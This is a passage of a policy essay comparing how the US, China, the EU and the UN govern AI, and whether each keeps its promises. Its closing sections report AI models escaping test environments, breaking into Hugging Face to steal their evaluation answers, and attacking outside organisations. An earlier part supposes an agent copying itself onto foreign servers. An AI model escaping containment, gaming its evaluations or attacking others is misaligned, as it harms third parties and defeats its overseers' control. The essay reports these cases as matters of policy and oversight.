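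The two orders differ in whether developers must cooperate. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. Trump's order lets officials examine the model itself, and they can learn more from that than from a company's report. But the company has to agree, so a developer with something to hide can legally refuse.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, whose four layers of control Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

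1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

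Banks have long organised their risk management in a similar way, but a bank also answers to a public supervisor who can fine it or take away its licence. The accord has no such supervisor, and it gives the government no penalty to impose if the auditor finds a serious fault and the board ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

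The administration argues that cooperation works better than regulation, a case Vice President JD Vance made at the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The argument has some force, since companies understand their own models better than officials do and can change their practices faster than Congress can pass a law. The signatories disagree about how far the accord goes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei's view is compatible with the text, which includes the possibility that Congress or regulators may eventually turn the measures into law.

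### Brussels and the national capitals

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between EU and national public authorities, with national authorities policing most uses of AI. Each of the 27 member states names at least one market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, test a system and order it off the market, as it can with other faulty products. If software for screening job applicants unfairly rejected women, the authority in the country concerned would investigate.

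The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office in Brussels. Lawmakers centralized this work because few officials have the necessary expertise, and because separate investigations by the 27 member states could reach different conclusions about the same model. The AI Office also supervises some products built on such a model when the same company makes both. A board of national representatives coordinates EU and national enforcement, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

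Duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Officials now start by asking the company for information. If the documents don't settle the matter, they can demand access to the model and evaluate it themselves or appoint experts to do so. They can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.

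A company that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned uses, national authorities can impose fines of up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million. A company that thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Companies need no such protection from WAICO or the White House accord, since neither can punish anyone.

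The Act applies to foreign companies too. A provider in Shenzhen or San Francisco that sells an AI system in the EU must follow the same rules as one in Paris, and often has to appoint an EU representative. The Act can also apply to a company that runs its system outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Otherwise, a European bank could avoid the rules by sending its customers' data to a contractor abroad and buying back the results.

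American officials object that such rules burden American companies, and people outside Europe never voted for the Act. China has weaker grounds to object, because under its own Initiative suppliers should obey the laws of any country they sell to. A Chinese company that sells a chatbot in Germany and complies with the AI Act is doing what the Chinese government says it should. The Act's rule on AI output used in the EU is harder to defend on those grounds, because it covers work done entirely in another country.

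### What the UN's experts asked for, and what they got

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body was most concerned about the countries left out of AI governance. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and a G7 ministerial statement. Only the seven G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. This supports China's complaint that a small group of countries writes the rules, though China is not one of the 118 because it had endorsed the G20's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023.

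The experts made seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel to report on what AI can do and what risks it poses
- a regular policy dialogue among governments, with other groups taking part
- an exchange to bring together the bodies that write technical standards
- a network of training centres
- a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and skills
- a common framework for governing and sharing the data used to train AI
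- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate all this

None of the seven would give the UN power over a company or a state. The experts considered an international agency, and compared AI with fields that already have one, such as nuclear energy, where inspectors visit sites to check that states are keeping their promises. They decided not to recommend one yet because governments had no shared understanding of the risks for an agency to act on, and lighter arrangements could start sooner and adapt as the technology changed. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, the experts said, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. They did not define how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be, so governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether such an institution is needed.

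UN member states took up the panel and the dialogue first, and in August 2025 the General Assembly agreed on their terms without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they publish a report summarising the evidence, without telling governments what to do. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

Agreement broke down over the choice of members. In February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and many European countries voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the panel can only write reports, the objection makes more sense as one about where those reports might lead. Evidence published under the UN's name can become the basis for rules, as the UN climate panel's reports did for climate treaties.

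The first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. TNW, drawing on Reuters, reports that the American side argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese side presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality. These positions are closer than they sound, because both governments promised to spread AI and asked other countries to use their technology, and neither asked for binding limits on what companies may build. The EU, by contrast, has such limits.

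### Where the answers meet

The United States and China have agreed on general language more than once. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and that July it adopted a nonbinding Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's text.

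More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi Declaration of February 2026, as did the EU. It calls for AI that is secure, trustworthy and widely shared, and relies on voluntary initiatives. The Trump administration had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris, and Kratsios rejected global governance at the Delhi summit itself. Washington evidently accepts shared language as long as no institution can use it to give orders.

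Talks between the US and Chinese governments have been more specific. Their officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that when Xi visited the White House days later, the two presidents agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

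Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. The United States and China would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese hopes went further. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three tasks for the November talks: agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control; settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report; and bring more countries into the discussion.

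The second of those tasks matters most for the alert channel. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory's test environment and began copying itself onto American servers. The laboratory might want to keep the failure quiet, and Beijing might fear that a warning would reveal how capable the model was. Without a definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting one, either government could wait and still say it had kept its word. The talks were due to advance in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit on 18 and 19 November, but the definition and deadline were still missing on 17 November. That day, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

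Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi nevertheless kept to their usual positions. Trump told the other leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi, by contrast, called for keeping the technology under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

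They came closer on weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may also require less, since an officer who approves an AI's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" but hardly in control.

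On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes close to that subject, but a shared requirement would need Washington to mandate testing, which it has so far left to companies.

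## Does each government practise what it proposes?

China already requires some developers to test their models before release, while the US government leaves such testing to the companies. But China's binding tests mostly check what chatbots say about politics, and this is where Chinese practice is hardest to reconcile with the rights, openness and diversity that its diplomats promise abroad. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher, regards China's 2025 action plan as written for foreign readers. In *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (2025), he says that China's real strategy is found in its domestic documents.

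### What Chinese developers must do at home

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company or laboratory keeps for its own use. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

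The same measures require providers to prevent discrimination, protect users' data and handle complaints, so "rights and interests" has some legal meaning within China. But those duties apply to companies, and they don't help users when the state wants a question left unanswered.

Under a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025, each provider compiles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. The provider also compiles at least 500 questions that the model should answer, some of them about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A chatbot that avoided Chinese politics altogether would therefore fail. The standard is formally voluntary, but it gives providers a benchmark for the mandatory security assessment.

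Other recent rules have less to do with politics. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethics rules and risk monitoring. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Providers would have to bring in a human when a user threatened suicide, and remind users to take a break after two hours. These rules fit the phrase "people-centered" well, although the companion proposal also included the usual political content rules.

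### How much the models hold back

Refusal rates can be a misleading measure of censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how American and Chinese models handled material from Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, which put it between OpenAI's GPT-5, at 1.2 percent, and GPT-4.1, at 3.9 percent.

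DeepSeek looks ordinary on those totals, but the topics differ. Those listed for DeepSeek include free speech in China and the political persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's include "political animosity" and "political discourse". The topics don't divide perfectly by country, because the researchers' emulation of ChatGPT also had trouble with Chinese topics such as the one-child policy. Still, an average over a broad range of articles will hide a model's silence on a few subjects.

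*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used a more targeted design, changing the political subject of a request and keeping the rest the same. When the Chinese models didn't comply in English, they usually refused outright. In Chinese they were much more likely to deflect, for example by sending the user to official channels or heavily qualifying the answer. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so an audit that counted only refusals would miss much of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

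The study also asked four Chinese models to judge whether various items could help people organise collectively. One model refused some of the work. The other three labelled political criticism with little potential for collective action as non-mobilizing 95.2 percent of the time, and they recognised apolitical coordination in every case. These three could evidently distinguish criticism from attempts to organise people, so confusion between the two probably does not explain their caution about criticism.

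The 5 percent limit on refusals may help explain the deflections, since a vague answer doesn't count as a refusal. But Chinese training text has been censored for years, and a model could learn to deflect from that text without any instruction from its developer. Neither study separates the two causes.

The US government's AI testing office, CAISI, has evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). CAISI has a stake in the results, because the Action Plan directs it to look for Communist Party talking points and its parent department promotes American AI exports. Comparisons that give American and Chinese models the same material are better evidence.

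Beijing replies that each state regulates AI according to its own conditions. In July 2026 China's internet regulator devoted a section of its initiative on AI agents to "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan noted in the DigiChina forum. Every country restricts some speech. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for instance, and China's 2023 Initiative asks suppliers to obey local law everywhere. The reply therefore answers the charge that China treats other governments unfairly. It is a weaker defence of the Initiative's "common values", which include democracy and freedom and are supposed to hold for all humanity.

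Chinese rules also affect people who use Chinese models abroad. If a ministry in Kenya adopts one, it gets the refusals that those rules encouraged, whether or not Kenyan law requires them. That is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI not erode other countries' cultures. Open weights are a partial remedy because they let the ministry retrain the model. The American company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that would discuss subjects the original avoided.

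### Open models and the offer to poorer countries

China's record best matches its promises on openness. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep publishing open-weight models that come close to the best American ones, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a powerful model, during the July 2026 conference at which Xi spoke. However, the companies publish these models largely for commercial reasons and could stop.

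Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives two reasons why people expect Chinese companies to move towards closed models. Larger models cost more to train, which makes paid, closed models more attractive, and more capable models are more dangerous to release. Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to abandon open source, but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

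Rebecca Arcesati, writing in the same forum, mentions media reports that China may restrict access to its open-source models. Arcesati can't tell whether the motive is concern about misaligned AI or fear of losing valuable know-how. Restricting a model because it is unusually good at hacking would fit the Initiative's call for controllable AI, but doing so to keep Chinese technology from competitors would look much like the American controls that Beijing condemns.

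Costigan and Schaefer have wider doubts about China's offer to developing countries. Costigan accepts that it will appeal to leaders of countries without a frontier laboratory, which are most of the world's countries, but expects Beijing's political preferences to come first, as in the case of Taiwan's language model. Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology, and notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies were not especially successful. Schaefer thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but that the test is whether a broader range of countries joins. Eight more governments signed within weeks, which partly resolves that doubt.

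The promised help is also small so far. Xi's 5,000 training places over five years, shared evenly among the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, come to seven or eight per country each year.

American promises to the same countries have produced little that anyone can check. By 27 August 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its programme for exporting packages of American AI. The Wilson Center found that the department had not publicly named a priority package and found no public financing commitment tied to one. In June the administration also temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. There may have been good security reasons for that, but a government deciding whether to build on American AI will see that Washington can withdraw access at short notice.

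### Light rules and a secret rulebook

The Trump administration has largely done what it said it would on domestic regulation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to fight such laws in court. The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the Action Plan and judged that by late August agencies had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. It could not verify any progress on 33.

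The US administration's campaign against state AI laws is hard to reconcile with Michael Kratsios's statement to governments in Delhi that AI governance must be local. The administration argues that one national standard would spare companies a patchwork of state rules. Its March 2026 proposal to Congress would leave states some powers, including over child protection and zoning. The argument for one standard is reasonable within a single national market, but it also supports common rules between countries, which Kratsios rejects.

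The voluntary testing scheme has drawn more criticism. On 4 August 2026 officials discussed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people with knowledge of the talks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that the government may classify. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model.

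Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though Chinese companies would have been unlikely to submit them voluntarily.

People who usually disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. Representative Lori Trahan wants the work moved to a civilian agency, where people can question it.

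On 9 September ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked President Trump to publish the framework. They warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. There is a good case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but a much weaker one for hiding which models are covered or which "trusted partners" get early access. Although China is secretive, it publishes the pass marks for its political tests.

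The White House has been more open about the accord it signed with six companies in September. On 3 December 2026 it announced dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
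| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But they are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The order is also odd, because companies are due to choose their auditors a month before the standards to be audited are due. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, since companies only "will aim" to hold one, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

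### Is neutrality a political standard?

American officials test Chinese models for political bias, but their July 2025 order on "woke AI" also sets a political condition for the models their own government buys. Mok sees the order as part of an effort to defend conservative viewpoints.

The administration answers that it wants developers to keep ideology out of their models, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for measures to prevent censorship. Its other defence, that the order covers only government purchases, is strong when compared with Chinese practice. An American company that ignores the neutrality rule loses federal contracts, while Chinese law bars a company that ignores "core socialist values" from offering its chatbot to the public.

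That difference in reach doesn't make the standard neutral, because the order singles out one ideology, DEI. If agencies published their purchasing decisions, outsiders could see whether they also reject models that slant to the right. The Wilson Center found no public record even of how agencies use CAISI's model evaluations when they buy AI.

### Europe postpones its own rules

The EU wrote binding duties for high-risk AI, then postponed them through a law known as the "digital omnibus". The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start. The deadline for software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

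The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons in its opening paragraphs. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and member states were late in setting up the authorities and testing arrangements. These delays made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of this support. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) explains that the final text sets fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty, but the same problem would recur if the standards were late again.

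MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had earlier opposed any delay but insisted that standards and national authorities had to be ready. They were not ready, and a company that has to guess what counts as adequate human oversight may spend heavily and still guess wrong, which small firms can least afford.

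Critics include European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, which called the Commission's wider package a rollback of digital rights when the package appeared in November 2025. Their case is strongest on who bears the effects of the delay. EU bodies and national governments missed their own deadlines, but job applicants and benefit claimants will wait 16 months longer for protection. Some may never get it for systems already in use, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems sold before the duties begin unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Lawmakers said they made their changes "without reducing the level of protection". That is true of most of the duties once they apply, but people have less protection in the months before.

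The omnibus did more than delay rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now need only take measures to support that understanding. The omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

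### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

The rules for general-purpose models are getting their first serious test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that the models did this to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

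*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission, but its AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said that the first requests to leading developers included a question about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

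Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews asked whether the law covers models that escape during tests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market". He says using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

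The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Duties that began only at release would achieve little, because a model can do harm before then. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes that Brussels has the legal powers, but says the AI Office needs more staff, expertise and political support to use them.

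Each side can cite the wording of the exemption. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models attacked real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and these developers say they meant to keep their models contained. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so the developers' defence would be weaker for any model that Europeans could already buy.

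Soares reports that OpenAI's models also escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software, and that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required. That failure counts against relying on companies to police themselves, but it also shows that a legal duty did not make OpenAI report. If the Commission loses the argument over testing, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory for months, beyond the reach of the AI Office, even though the model could still escape.
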